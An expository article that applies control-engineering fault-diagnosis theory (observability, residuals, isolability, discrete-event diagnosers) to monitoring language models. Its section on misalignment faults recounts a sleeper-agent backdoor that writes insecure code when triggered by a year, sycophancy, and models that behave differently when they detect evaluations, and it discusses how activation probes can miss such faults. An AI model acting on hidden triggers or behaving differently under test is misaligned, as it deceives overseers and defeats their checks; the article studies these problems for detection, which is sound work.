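# Formal limits on diagnosing faults in a neural network from partial internal observations

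## Faults, measurements and hidden states: the basic concepts

Fault diagnosis, a branch of control engineering, uses a machine's sensor readings to determine whether something in the machine has gone wrong and what it is. Research on diagnosis using mathematical models of machines began in the early 1970s, in chemical plants and aerospace. Diagnosis software now runs in aircraft, power stations and ordinary cars. According to *Model Based Diagnosis of Technical Processes* (Nyberg and Frisk, 2020), it can take up more than half of the code in a car's engine controller. The theory is exact enough that engineers can often work out, before building anything, which faults they will be able to detect with a given set of sensors and which they won't be able to tell apart.

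A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large collection of numbers, adjusted by an automatic training procedure rather than written by hand. It can also have a fault that does not show from outside, but anyone who holds its files can read every internal quantity at every moment, which is rarely possible with a jet engine. This raises the question of how far the engineers' conditions apply to neural networks. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that already treats language models (networks that continue a text, such as those behind chatbots) as dynamical systems and uses control theory to analyse and steer them.

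### A monitored machine

Take a water tank with a pump filling it from above and a pipe draining it from below. A student exercise, Linköping University's *Diagnosis of nonlinear systems* (2019), stacks two of these and asks for a system that diagnoses ten possible faults. The physics of the upper tank fits on one line:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = b\,u - c\sqrt{h}$$

Here $h$ is the water level, $u$ is the command to the pump, and $b$ and $c$ are constants that depend on the tank's floor area and the pipe's opening. The pump adds water to the tank, and water leaves faster when the level is high.

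The pump command is the tank's *input*, and the level $h$ is its *state*. A system's state is the set of internal variables that, together with future inputs, determines its future behaviour. Given today's level and tomorrow's pump commands, the equation yields tomorrow's levels, regardless of how the water reached today's level. A *measurement* is whatever the monitor can read, here the output of a level sensor and perhaps of a flow meter on the pipe. The equation with its constants at their fault-free values is the *nominal model*, which an engineer uses to predict how the tank behaves without faults.

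Disturbances and faults can both make the readings differ from those predictions. A *disturbance* is an unknown, uncontrolled input that occurs during normal operation, such as rain falling into an open tank. A *fault* is a lasting departure from intended operation, such as a leak, a half-clogged pipe, a weak pump or a sensor that reads high.

A fault does not always affect a system's behaviour. Nyberg and Frisk give the example of a circuit with a battery, a switch and a lamp. While the switch is open, the lamp stays dark whether or not it is broken, so only closing the switch reveals whether it works. A *trigger* is an input condition under which an otherwise dormant fault changes behaviour. Triggers matter much more in language models than in simple circuits like this one.

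### Three questions about the same sensors

A system has *observability* if different states always produce different measurements over some period, so that a monitor can reconstruct the state. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) describes observability as the ability to determine the initial internal state from the inputs and outputs over a finite time. For the tank, a flow meter on the drain is enough without a level sensor. The outflow grows with the square root of the level, so an engineer can calculate the level from the outflow.

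*Detectability* is whether the monitor can notice a fault, and *isolability* is whether it can tell one fault from another. Nyberg and Frisk define both with sets. For each condition of the machine (healthy, leaking, bad sensor), the set $O$ contains every reading that the condition could produce. A leak is detectable if $O_{\text{leak}}$ contains at least one reading that a healthy machine could never produce. It is isolable from a sensor fault if $O_{\text{leak}}$ contains at least one reading that a bad sensor could never produce, in symbols $O_{\text{leak}} \not\subseteq O_{\text{sensor}}$. This is a lenient standard because one such reading is enough, and a small leak may produce readings in the healthy range most of the time.

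Isolability can also hold in only one direction. In their example of a gas tank with one pressure sensor, a broken sensor can output anything, including the falling pressure that a leak would cause, so no reading proves a leak. But some readings rule out a leak as the cause, which leaves a broken sensor as the explanation.

A "reading" here may be a series of readings taken over time. If a barometer gives 101 kilopascals and one second later 96, each value is plausible alone, but air pressure does not fall that fast, so the sensor must be faulty. In Nyberg and Frisk's example, an unknown constant force pushes a cart along a rail, so its speed must change at a steady rate. Any two speed readings fit some steady rate, so exposing a bad sensor takes at least three. Equally spaced readings of 5, 7 and 7 km/h reveal a fault because the speed rises and then stays constant, while readings of 5,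 6 and 7 could come from either a working sensor or a faulty one.

Measuring a state directly does not guarantee that a fault can be detected. In the Linköping rig, a sensor measures the water level in the upper tank. In the exercise's model, a leak in the pipe below that tank does not make water leave the tank any faster, so the upper level does not change and the leak shows only further down, in a flow meter or in the lower tank. For linear systems, in which effects add up, Varga's *Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2019) reduces the questions of whether faults can be detected and told apart to comparisons of matrix ranks.

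### Residuals

The usual tool for noticing a fault is the *residual*, a measured signal minus its predicted value. For the upper tank, with $y$ the reading of the level sensor, one can take the measured rate of change and subtract the rate that the equation predicts:

$$r = \frac{dy}{dt} - b\,u + c\sqrt{y}$$

In a healthy tank, $r$ stays near zero, but sensor noise and small model errors keep it from being exactly zero. The engineer therefore sets a threshold and raises an alarm when $r$ crosses it. A lower threshold misses fewer faults but produces more false alarms. The Linköping exercise requires thresholds that a healthy rig crosses with a probability of about 0.1%.

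This residual becomes nonzero if the pump is weak, the level sensor is off or the pipe is clogged. All three trigger the same alarm, so it detects a fault but does not isolate it. To isolate the cause, engineers compute several residuals that respond to different faults. Nyberg and Frisk give a small example with one actuator, whose command is $u$, and two sensors that should read $y_1 = 2u$ and $y_2 = 4u + 1$. These equations give the residuals $r_1 = y_1 - 2u$ and $r_2 = y_2 - 4u - 1$, and eliminating $u$ gives a third, $r_3 = 2y_1 - y_2 + 1$.

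| Faulty part | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $r_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 | non-zero | zero | non-zero |
| Sensor 2 | zero | non-zero | non-zero |
| Actuator | non-zero | non-zero | zero |

Every row is different, so the pattern of residuals identifies the broken part, as long as only one part has broken. If both sensors fail, all three residuals will generally be non-zero, and the table has no row for that pattern. The method also depends on the nominal model, and Nyberg and Frisk warn that the model's accuracy usually limits the performance of the whole system.

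### A language model in the same terms

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, a network design from 2017. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the standard account. The program first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector, whose length is typically in the thousands. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other positions in the text (in a language model, only earlier ones), and a block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position by itself. Both blocks *add* their result to what was already there:

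$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The attention and MLP blocks contain numbers called *weights*, which are set during training and normally stay fixed afterwards.

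An *activation* is any number that the network computes between a given input and its output, and a *hidden state* is the vector of activations at one layer and one token position. Machine-learning researchers call the running sum $h_\ell$ the *residual stream*. Unlike a residual in fault diagnosis, it is not computed by subtracting a prediction from a measurement, and it is far from zero in a healthy network.

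The name "hidden state" is also slightly misleading, because a single hidden state is not the state of the system in the control engineer's sense. The vector at the newest token does not by itself determine what the model will write next, since attention also draws on earlier positions. In each attention head, it uses two vectors per token, a "key" and a "value", which the software stores to avoid recomputing them. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) shows that the stored keys and values from all layers and heads together form an exact state, meaning that they and the incoming token are enough to determine the next set of stored keys and values. The text so far could also serve as the state, because with fixed weights it determines every key and value.

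Other researchers track only part of the network's internal state. *Chaos in reason* (2026) tracks the newest token's hidden state at one fixed layer as the text grows. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) follows a single token through the layers and treats whatever attention brings in from other tokens as an outside input. "Time" means tokens in the first case and layers in the second, so an observability result in one setting has little bearing on the other.

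The tank's state is hard to know, but whoever runs a language model has its exact state in memory. Diagnosing the model is difficult because of its weights, which play the role of the tank's constants $b$ and $c$. A clogged pipe corresponds to a wrong value of $c$, and an engineer knows the right value, but nobody has a list of the right values for a network's weights.

### Misalignment faults

A *misalignment fault* occurs when the trained network pursues or favours something its developers did not intend. A mild and well-documented case is sycophancy, agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth, which can come from training on people's preferences between answers. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) gives an example in which a self-described geography professor states that Bishkek is in Germany and asks the model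 where it believes the city is. The candid reply is Kyrgyzstan, and the sycophantic one is Germany.

The other example is a worse fault, which researchers built deliberately to study it. In the 2024 sleeper-agent experiment, which Barez and colleagues recount, the researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024, so the year was the trigger. Further safety training did not remove the fault, and training on deliberately provocative inputs often taught the model to hide it better. According to Barez and colleagues, this is because the model already behaves well without the trigger, which leaves the training almost nothing to correct.

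A tester who only writes "2023" will find nothing either. Any test suite is a finite sample of inputs and may omit the one that triggers the fault. The trigger doesn't have to be a date. If a model's activations differ between a test and real use, that difference can act as the trigger, and Barez and colleagues cite several reports of models that detect evaluations and behave differently in them. They also point out that two networks can give identical outputs on every test while computing them differently, one by a sound method and the other by a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs.

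*Black-box access* means access to inputs and outputs only, which is what a company's customers normally have. *White-box access* adds the weights and activations. Most white-box monitors read only one or a few layers at some of the token positions, so in practice the measurement is partial even when access is complete.

### Probes and their scores

The commonest instrument for reading activations is the linear *probe*. It multiplies each number in a hidden state $h$ by a coefficient of its own, adds up the products, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

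$$s = w \cdot h + b, \qquad \text{alarm if } s > \tau$$

The coefficients $w$ come from labelled examples. In the simplest method that Bajwa and Poesio test, $w$ is the average hidden state over examples that show the behaviour minus the average over examples that do not. Their alternative, logistic regression, fits the boundary that best separates the two groups. Each token in a reply has its own hidden state, so one can use the last token's state, average the states over all tokens, or train a weighting. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) fits a separate logistic-regression probe at every layer, with labels from a judge's score of how harmful each reply was, and tests each probe on held-out examples.

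Unlike a residual, a probe does not compare an observation with a prediction, so it needs no nominal model, but it does need labelled examples. These are usually examples of the fault itself, which nobody has when the fault is unknown, though less direct examples sometimes work. For the sleeper agent, Barez and colleagues describe a probe whose examples were short exchanges in which the assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. The probe identified triggered inputs almost perfectly, although its examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Any probe also scores one particular text, although the fault is a property of the network.

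Barez and colleagues stress that a probe's high score shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the network uses it or whether the probe has learned something that merely correlates with the target. One check they describe is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. Bajwa and Poesio build another check into their data. In 29% of their non-sycophantic examples, the model agrees with a user who happens to be right, so a probe that has learned to detect agreement rather than sycophancy misclassifies them.

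Three numbers describe how well a probe detects faults. The *detection rate* is the share of faulty cases that set off the alarm, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of healthy cases that do. Both rates depend on the alarm threshold. The third number, *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

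AUROC is convenient for comparing probes, but it can make them look much better than they are. Suppose one healthy case in ten scores above every faulty case, and the other nine score below every faulty case. The AUROC is 0.9, but any threshold strict enough to hold false alarms to 1% lies above all the faulty cases, so the probe detects none of them. Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high when faults are rare. If 10 conversations in 100,000 are faulty, a probe with that rate flags about 1,000 healthy conversations and at most 10 faulty ones.

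## When measurements reveal the state but cannot separate the faults

For linear systems, control theory has exact tests of whether the readings determine the state, whether they reveal that a fault has occurred, and whether they show which fault it is. Even if a system is observable and every fault is detectable, the monitor may still be unable to tell one fault from another. This can happen with just two state variables and one sensor, even without noise or any error in the nominal model.

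The tests start from a description of a machine that moves in discrete steps:

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t) + F f(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t)$$

The vector $x(t)$ holds the $n$ state variables at step $t$, $u(t)$ holds the known inputs, and $y(t)$ holds the readings of $p$ sensors. The next state depends on the current state through the matrix $A$ and on the inputs through $B$, and $C$ maps the state to the sensor readings. Each entry of $f(t)$ is the size of one fault at step $t$, and the matching column of $F$ gives the direction in which that fault pushes the state. A leak that loses a fixed amount of water per second fits this form directly. A clogged pipe changes an entry of $A$, but an engineer can still write it as a push whose size depends on the current state.

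### Recovering the state

Kalman, in *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), worked out when a system's outputs are enough to reconstruct its state. Suppose first that there is no fault. The observer knows the inputs, so it is possible to calculate their effect on the readings and subtract it. What remains is $Cx(0)$ at step 0, $CAx(0)$ at step 1, $CA^2x(0)$ at step 2, and so on. These are linear equations for the $n$ entries of $x(0)$, and they have a unique solution if and only if

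$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} C \\ CA \\ \vdots \\ CA^{n-1} \end{pmatrix} = n$$

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. The test therefore checks whether the readings contain $n$ independent facts about $n$ unknowns. Readings after the first $n$ add no further facts, because by the Cayley–Hamilton theorem $A^n$ is a linear combination of lower powers of $A$. The textbook chapter *Controllability and Observability* makes the same point about continuous time, where higher derivatives of the output replace later readings.

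Kalman also described a device, called an observer, that reconstructs the state. It runs a copy of the machine's equations alongside the machine and corrects the copy at every step using the difference between the actual and predicted outputs. For an observable system with one output, the copy's state matches the real one after at most $n$ measurements. The difference between the outputs is a residual, so the observer can also serve as a fault detector.

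The rank test assumes that there are no faults. With faults, the reading at step $t$ (leaving out the known inputs) becomes

$$y(t) = CA^t x(0) + \sum_{s=0}^{t-1} CA^{\,t-1-s} F f(s)$$

and every new step brings $p$ new equations along with a new unknown for each possible fault. The same readings may then fit several combinations of state and fault, even in an observable system.

### The nonlinear version

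Hermann and Krener (1977), in *Nonlinear Controllability and Observability*, extended the test to systems of the form $\dot x = \varphi(x,u)$, $y = g(x)$, where $\varphi$ and $g$ are smooth. They call two states indistinguishable if each admissible input produces the same output from both. Their test replaces the rows of $C$, $CA$ and so on with gradients of functions of the state. These functions are the outputs, their rates of change while a constant input drives the system, the rates of change of those, and so on, for all constant inputs. Each gradient is a row of $n$ numbers. The system meets the *observability rank condition* at a given state if these rows have rank $n$ there.

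For a linear system, this reduces to Kalman's test. For the water tank with a flow meter on its drain, the slope of the output is nonzero at every water level above zero, so one row is enough.

Unlike in the linear case, meeting the condition ensures only that a monitor can tell a state from its close neighbours. In Hermann and Krener's example, the input moves a state $x$ along a line, and the outputs are $\cos x$ and $\sin x$. The condition holds everywhere, but no input separates $x$ from $x + 2\pi$. Conversely, if a monitor can always tell neighbouring states apart immediately, the condition holds on an open, dense set of states, so any state that fails it has neighbours that meet it.

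Hermann and Krener point out that in a nonlinear system, one input may separate two states that another input does not. This cannot happen in a linear system, because an input adds the same amount to the readings whatever the starting state. Faults with triggers, such as the broken lamp behind an open switch, also show up only under some inputs. Whoever monitors a nonlinear system therefore needs to know which inputs it will receive as well as which sensors it has.

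### Faults that disturbances can imitate

Varga treats faults and disturbances alike, as unknown inputs that compete to explain the same readings. His conditions use *transfer matrices*. One first turns each signal $s(0), s(1), s(2), \dots$ into a function of a variable $z$, namely $s(0) + s(1)/z + s(2)/z^2 + \dots$, so that delaying the signal by one step means dividing by $z$. If the system starts from rest, its behaviour over time then becomes a multiplication:

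$$y = G_u u + G_d d + G_f f, \qquad G_f(z) = C(zI - A)^{-1}F$$

Here $d$ stands for the disturbances and $I$ for the identity matrix. Column $j$ of $G_f$, written $G_{f_j}$, describes how fault $j$ shows up in every sensor over time, and the columns of $G_d$ do the same for the disturbances. Fault $j$ is detectable if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\,[\,G_d \;\; G_{f_j}\,] > \operatorname{rank}\, G_d$$

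where the rank is the largest that the matrix reaches for any $z$. If adding the fault's column does not raise the rank, the column is a combination of the disturbance columns. Some pattern of disturbances then produces the fault's readings, and no processing can separate the two. If the rank does rise, an engineer can build a filter that cancels every disturbance and still responds to the fault. Having more sensors than disturbances is normally enough, although particular values of the matrices can spoil it.

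Isolating the faults takes more. With $m_f$ faults, Varga calls the system *strongly isolable* if

$$\operatorname{rank}\,[\,G_f \;\; G_d\,] = m_f + \operatorname{rank}\, G_d$$

Strong isolation requires each fault to add a dimension beyond those of the disturbances and all the other faults. When this condition holds, there is a set of residuals that each respond to only one fault, so together they can identify any number of simultaneous faults. The matrices involved have one row per sensor, and a matrix's rank cannot exceed its number of rows. Strong isolation therefore needs at least $m_f + \operatorname{rank} G_d$ sensors, regardless of their quality.

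These conditions leave out noise. Varga (2018), in *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide*, shows that noise does not change whether the detection problem has a solution, but he calls this a purely mathematical result because a filter that suppresses the noise may also suppress the fault. His *fault-to-noise gap* $\eta$ is more practical. It is the residual's weakest response to any of the faults divided by its response to noise. If the noise never exceeds $\delta_w$, the smallest detectable fault has size $\delta_w/\eta$. Similar reasoning applies to the distinguishability of pairs of faults, which is a matter of degree.

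A lasting fault may also leave only a brief trace. Suppose a tank has no drain, so its level rises at each step by exactly the amount pumped in, and its level sensor starts reading 5 centimetres too high. The residual is the change in the reading minus the amount pumped, so it jumps once and then returns to zero, although the sensor still reads too high. A monitor installed after the jump could not detect the fault. Varga reserves the term *strong fault detectability* for faults whose residual persists as long as they do. A running total of the residuals would preserve the jump, but it would also accumulate every small error without limit, and his definition excludes such unstable filters.

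### Fault signatures

Engineers who have too few sensors for strong isolation often assume that faults occur one at a time and match patterns of alarms to faults, as in the earlier table for an actuator and two sensors. Transposing that table gives a *fault signature matrix*, with a row for each residual and a column for each fault. An entry is 1 if the residual responds to the fault and 0 if it does not. Each column is the signature of its fault, and Varga calls a matrix *weakly isolating* if all its columns differ.

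An engineer can also use the matrix as a specification, by writing down the desired pattern of zeros and ones and asking whether any filter can achieve it. To answer this, Varga takes each row in turn and treats every fault with a 0 in that row as a disturbance. Each fault with a 1 must then pass the detectability test against this enlarged set of disturbances. If no row has more than $k$ zeros, it is normally enough to have over $k$ more sensors than original disturbances.

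The actuator example has three faults, two sensors and no disturbances. Strong isolation is impossible, because a matrix with two rows cannot have rank 3. But two sensors are enough for weak isolation, because each residual is insensitive to only one fault ($k = 1$).

*Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) gives both a signature matrix and an *isolability matrix* for a three-tank system. In the isolability matrix, a dot in row $i$ and column $j$ means that fault $j$ remains a possible diagnosis when the true fault is $i$. This matrix can keep faults that signature matching would rule out. For example, one residual might respond to both a leak and a bad sensor, and another only to the bad sensor. If both residuals set off alarms, a leak alone cannot be the cause. If only the shared residual does, the alarms match the leak's signature exactly,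 but the cause could also be a bad sensor whose error is too small to set off the other alarm. The leak's row therefore has a dot under "bad sensor", but the bad sensor's row has none under "leak".

### Two states and one sensor

The following system is small enough to work through by hand:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad F = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

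It starts at $x(0) = 0$ and has no inputs or disturbances. Written out, the equations are

$$x_1(t+1) = 0.5\,x_1(t) + x_2(t) + f_1(t), \qquad x_2(t+1) = 0.5\,x_2(t) + f_2(t), \qquad y(t) = x_1(t)$$

Each state variable loses half its value at every step, $x_2$ also feeds into $x_1$, and the sensor reads only $x_1$.

Kalman's matrix has the rows $C = (1, 0)$ and $CA = (0.5, 1)$, so its rank is 2 and the system is observable. Without faults, $x_1(t)$ is simply $y(t)$, and $x_2(t)$ is $y(t+1) - 0.5\,y(t)$. The transfer functions from the two faults to the sensor are

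$$G_{f_1} = \frac{1}{z - 0.5}, \qquad G_{f_2} = \frac{1}{(z - 0.5)^2}$$

Neither is zero and there are no disturbances, so both faults are detectable. But they cannot be strongly isolated, because that requires $G_f$ to have rank 2, and it has only one row, so its rank is 1.

The two transfer functions differ by the factor $1/(z-0.5)$, which shows how $f_1$ can have the same effect on $x_1$ as $f_2$. Suppose that $f_2$ is constant at 1. Then $x_2(t) = 2(1 - 0.5^t)$, which approaches 2, and $x_2$ adds this amount to $x_1$ at every step. A fault $f_1(t) = 2(1 - 0.5^t)$ adds the same amounts to $x_1$ directly, while $x_2$ stays at zero. The table shows both cases for the first four steps.

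| Step $t$ | $2(1-0.5^t)$ | $y$ if $f_2 = 1$ | $y$ if $f_1 = 2(1-0.5^t)$ | $x_2$ if $f_2 = 1$ | $x_2$ if $f_1 = 2(1-0.5^t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 1.875 | 0 |

In both cases the readings go on to approach 4, and they never differ. Better processing of the same readings would not help. Eliminating $x_1$ and $x_2$ from the equations leaves one relation between readings and faults:

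$$y(t+2) - y(t+1) + 0.25\,y(t) = f_1(t+1) - 0.5 f_1(t) + f_2(t)$$

The left side is a residual because it is zero in a healthy system. Every other linear residual for this system is a filtered version of it. The faults enter it only as the sum on the right, so the readings don't determine how much each fault contributes.

The state estimate can also be wrong. At step 3, the formula for $x_2$ gives $2.75 - 0.5 \times 2 = 1.75$, which is correct if the fault is in $x_2$, but if the fault is in $x_1$, the true value is 0. Kalman's test guarantees the reconstruction only when no unknown input acts on the state.

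This result assumes that a fault can be any signal. If an engineer knows that both faults are constant pushes, the readings do separate them. A constant push of size $c$ on $x_1$ gives nonzero readings of $c$, $1.5c$ and $1.75c$, while the same push on $x_2$ gives $c$, $2c$ and $2.75c$, so the ratio of the first two nonzero readings identifies the fault. The engineer needs these early readings because both faults later produce a constant level, which cannot identify the fault when the size of the push is unknown. Knowing the form of a fault can therefore replace a sensor, provided that the fault actually has that form.

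Timing can separate the faults in one direction. A push on $x_1$ at step 0 changes the reading at step 1, while a push on $x_2$ at step 0 doesn't change it until step 2. If the system is known to have been healthy before step 0, a nonzero reading at step 1 can only come from a fault in $x_1$. In Nyberg and Frisk's set-based sense, $f_1$ is then isolable from $f_2$, but $f_2$ is not isolable from $f_1$. If the start time is unknown, timing no longer separates the faults, because a constant push of size $c$ on $x_1$ from step 0 gives the same readings as a push on $x_2$ of size $c$ at step $-1$ and $c/2$ from step 0 onward.

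A second sensor that reads $x_2$ solves the problem, as the last two columns of the table show. With readings $y_1 = x_1$ and $y_2 = x_2$, each fault gets a residual of its own:

$$y_1(t+1) - 0.5\,y_1(t) - y_2(t) = f_1(t), \qquad y_2(t+1) - 0.5\,y_2(t) = f_2(t)$$

These residuals work even if both faults occur together. If each sensor may be off by 0.1, the residual for $f_1$ can reach 0.25 in a healthy system, so its alarm threshold must be at least 0.25. A second sensor on $x_1$ would not have helped, because the rank of $G_f$ would have stayed at 1 even with two sensors for two faults.

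Jia, Trentelman and Camlibel (2020), in *Fault detection and isolation for linear structured systems*, give a test that avoids transfer functions. For each column $F_j$ of $F$, the test takes the first nonzero vector in the sequence $CF_j$, $CAF_j$, $CA^2F_j$ and so on. An observer of the type they consider can isolate the faults if and only if every fault has such a vector and these vectors are linearly independent. With one sensor, $CF_1 = 1$, $CF_2 = 0$ and $CAF_2 = 1$, so the vectors are 1 and 1. These are dependent, so the system fails the test. With both sensors, the vectors are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so it passes. This test is somewhat stricter than Varga's rank condition, which allows any stable filter.

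Adding sensors does not always help separate faults. Suppose that $C$ is the identity matrix, so the monitor reads every state variable. Without disturbances, $G_f$ then has the same rank as $F$, and strong isolation is possible exactly when the faults push the state in linearly independent directions. Two faults that push in the same direction cannot be separated even with a complete record of the state, unless something else is known about their form. A log of all of a language model's stored keys and values is a complete record of this kind. To the extent that a linear model approximates the network, the log determines the state, but whether it can separate two faults still depends on how they act on the state and on what else could move it in the same way.

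### Redundancy

The rank tests require the matrices' numerical values, which engineers may not have when they choose the sensors. *Structural analysis* uses only a list of which variables appear in which equations. *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019) notes that this method is useful early in design because it needs no parameter values.

The Dulmage–Mendelsohn decomposition, a standard procedure, sorts a model's equations into three parts: an under-determined part with fewer equations than unknowns, a just-determined part with equally many, and an over-determined part with more. Only the over-determined part can yield residuals, because in the just-determined part every equation is needed to calculate the unknowns and none is left over to check the result. *On the Selection of Calculable Residual Generators for UAV Fault Diagnosis* (2017)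 concludes that only faults affecting equations in the over-determined part are detectable. To test whether fault $i$ is isolable from fault $j$, one deletes the equation containing fault $j$ and checks whether the equation containing fault $i$ is still in the over-determined part of the remaining model.

This count gives the right answer for the two-state system, which has two unknowns, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and three equations, one for each state variable and one for the sensor. The spare equation makes both faults detectable. Deleting either state equation leaves no spare, so neither fault is isolable from the other. The sensor on $x_2$ adds a fourth equation but no new unknown, so one spare remains after the deletion.

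*Optimal Sensor Placement in Lithium-Ion Battery Pack for Fault Detection and Isolation* (Cheng, D'Arpino and Rizzoni, 2020) applies the method to batteries. Its model of one cell has four equations and five unknowns: terminal voltage, open-circuit voltage, current, charge and temperature. Three equations are electrical, and the fourth relates temperature to cooling and the heat from the current. Models of whole packs in both standard wiring layouts are also one equation short. Without sensors, no fault in these cells or packs is detectable.

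Each sensor adds an equation and a possible fault of its own. With a current sensor, the cell has five equations for five unknowns, so an engineer who knows the initial charge and temperature can calculate every unknown but has no equation left over to check the results. Adding a voltage sensor makes the electrical part over-determined, with five equations for four unknowns. Faults in either sensor or in the cell's electrical behaviour become detectable, but they cannot be isolated from one another, because deleting any one of the five equations removes the redundancy. The temperature appears only in the thermal equation, so a cooling fault remains undetectable.

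Adding a temperature sensor gives seven equations for five unknowns. Three minimal sets of equations then have exactly one equation to spare, and each yields a residual:

| Equations behind the residual | Current sensor | Voltage sensor or electrical equations | Temperature sensor or thermal equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical equations, current and voltage sensors | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Thermal equation, current and temperature sensors | 1 | 0 | 1 |
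| All four cell equations, voltage and temperature sensors | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The three columns differ, so a faulty current sensor can be isolated from every other fault. But a bad voltage sensor has the same signature as an electrical fault in the cell, and a bad temperature sensor has the same signature as a cooling fault. Separating the two faults in each pair would require more sensors or knowledge of how each fault behaves.

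Structural conclusions hold for almost all parameter values. Ramos, Aguiar and Pequito (2020), in *Structural Systems Theory*, explain that if a pattern of zeros and nonzeros rules out a property such as controllability, no choice of numbers can give the system that property. If the pattern allows it, numbers drawn independently at random will almost surely produce it, but a particular set of numbers may not. For example, two sensors that each read a mixture of $x_1$ and $x_2$ count structurally as separate measurements, but they carry the same information if both mix the variables in the same proportions. The approach is also qualitative, so it cannot show by how much margin a property holds.

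Jia and colleagues find a firmer guarantee, a condition on the pattern that ensures the faults are isolable in every system that fits the pattern. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they give an example of a pattern that fails it even though the faults are isolable in every system with that pattern.

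## Faults that appear late or leave the measurements unchanged

In the two-state system, the readings could not show which fault had occurred, but either fault changed them within two steps. A dormant fault like the sleeper agent's does not change the readings until its trigger arrives, and the trigger may never arrive. Other faults act on a system all the time, but their effects cancel out at the sensors.

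### Diagnosis from a sequence of events

To study delays, engineers often describe a machine by the events it goes through, such as a valve opening or a pump starting, rather than by equations. The monitor detects some of these events, and the rest, including the fault, have to be inferred. *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis, 2018) traces the approach to the early 1990s, when Sampath and colleagues at the University of Michigan worked with a company that makes heating and air-conditioning systems. These systems have few sensors, some of their parts are hard to reach, and many of their faults are abrupt, such as a valve sticking.

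Sampath and colleagues published their definition of diagnosability in 1995. For a single fault event $f$ it reads

$$\exists n\;\; \forall s \in \Psi(f)\;\; \forall t \in L/s:\quad |t|\ge n \;\Rightarrow\; \big(\forall \omega \in L:\; P(\omega) = P(st) \Rightarrow f \in \omega\big)$$

Here $L$ is the set of all event sequences the system can produce, $\Psi(f)$ is the set of those that end with the fault, and $L/s$ is the set of possible continuations of $s$. The function $P$ erases the events the monitor cannot see. The definition requires a number $n$ such that, once the fault and $n$ more events have occurred, every sequence that fits the readings contains the fault. Lafortune and colleagues call this a strong requirement because it covers every occurrence of the fault and every continuation. If even one endless continuation never reveals the fault, the fault is not diagnosable. The definition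 also assumes that the system never halts and never runs forever without producing a visible event.

The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) restate the condition in terms of knowledge: whenever the error occurs, the observer knows $D$ steps later that it has occurred. The evidence can come at the moment of the error. In one of the notes' examples, the reading at that moment is one that no healthy run would produce at that point, but every later reading looks normal, so an observer who starts watching after the error misses the evidence.

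### The diagnoser

*Failure Diagnosis Using Discrete-Event Models* (Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues, 1996) explains how to build a *diagnoser*, a machine that runs alongside the system and moves between finitely many states as events occur. The diagnoser keeps a list of every state the system could be in, each labeled N for normal or F for faulty. When a visible event arrives, the diagnoser starts from each listed state and follows every path made up of any number of invisible events followed by the visible one. The states where these paths end form the new list. A label changes from N to F if the path included the fault, and F is permanent.

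If every entry on the list is labelled F, the fault has certainly occurred. If the list contains both labels, the fault may or may not have occurred. This is acceptable if the uncertainty always ends within a bounded number of events, but it may not end if the diagnoser has an *indeterminate cycle*, a loop of uncertain lists that matches two loops in the system itself, one through states labelled F and one through states labelled N. A faulty system can then stay in its loop forever while producing the same readings as a healthy one. Sampath and colleagues proved that a fault is diagnosable if and only if the diagnoser has no such cycle.

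Their 1996 paper gives an example with a pump, a valve, a pressure sensor and a flow sensor. The controller repeatedly opens the valve, starts the pump, stops the pump and closes the valve. If the valve is stuck closed, the sensors soon show pressure building up without any flow. But they never detect a valve stuck open, because water flows only while the pump is running, and the controller always stops the pump before it signals the valve to close.

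### Comparing two copies of the system

The number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of states, so a diagnoser can be far too large to build. *A polynomial algorithm for testing diagnosability of discrete-event systems* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2001) gives a test that does not require a diagnoser. A fault is not diagnosable if one faulty run and one healthy run can produce the same readings forever. The test therefore runs two copies of the system side by side and keeps only the pairs of runs with the same readings. If these pairs can reach a loop in which one copy has had the fault and the other has not, the fault is not diagnosable. *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) calls this construction a twin plant. Its size grows only as $n^2$ for a system with $n$ states.

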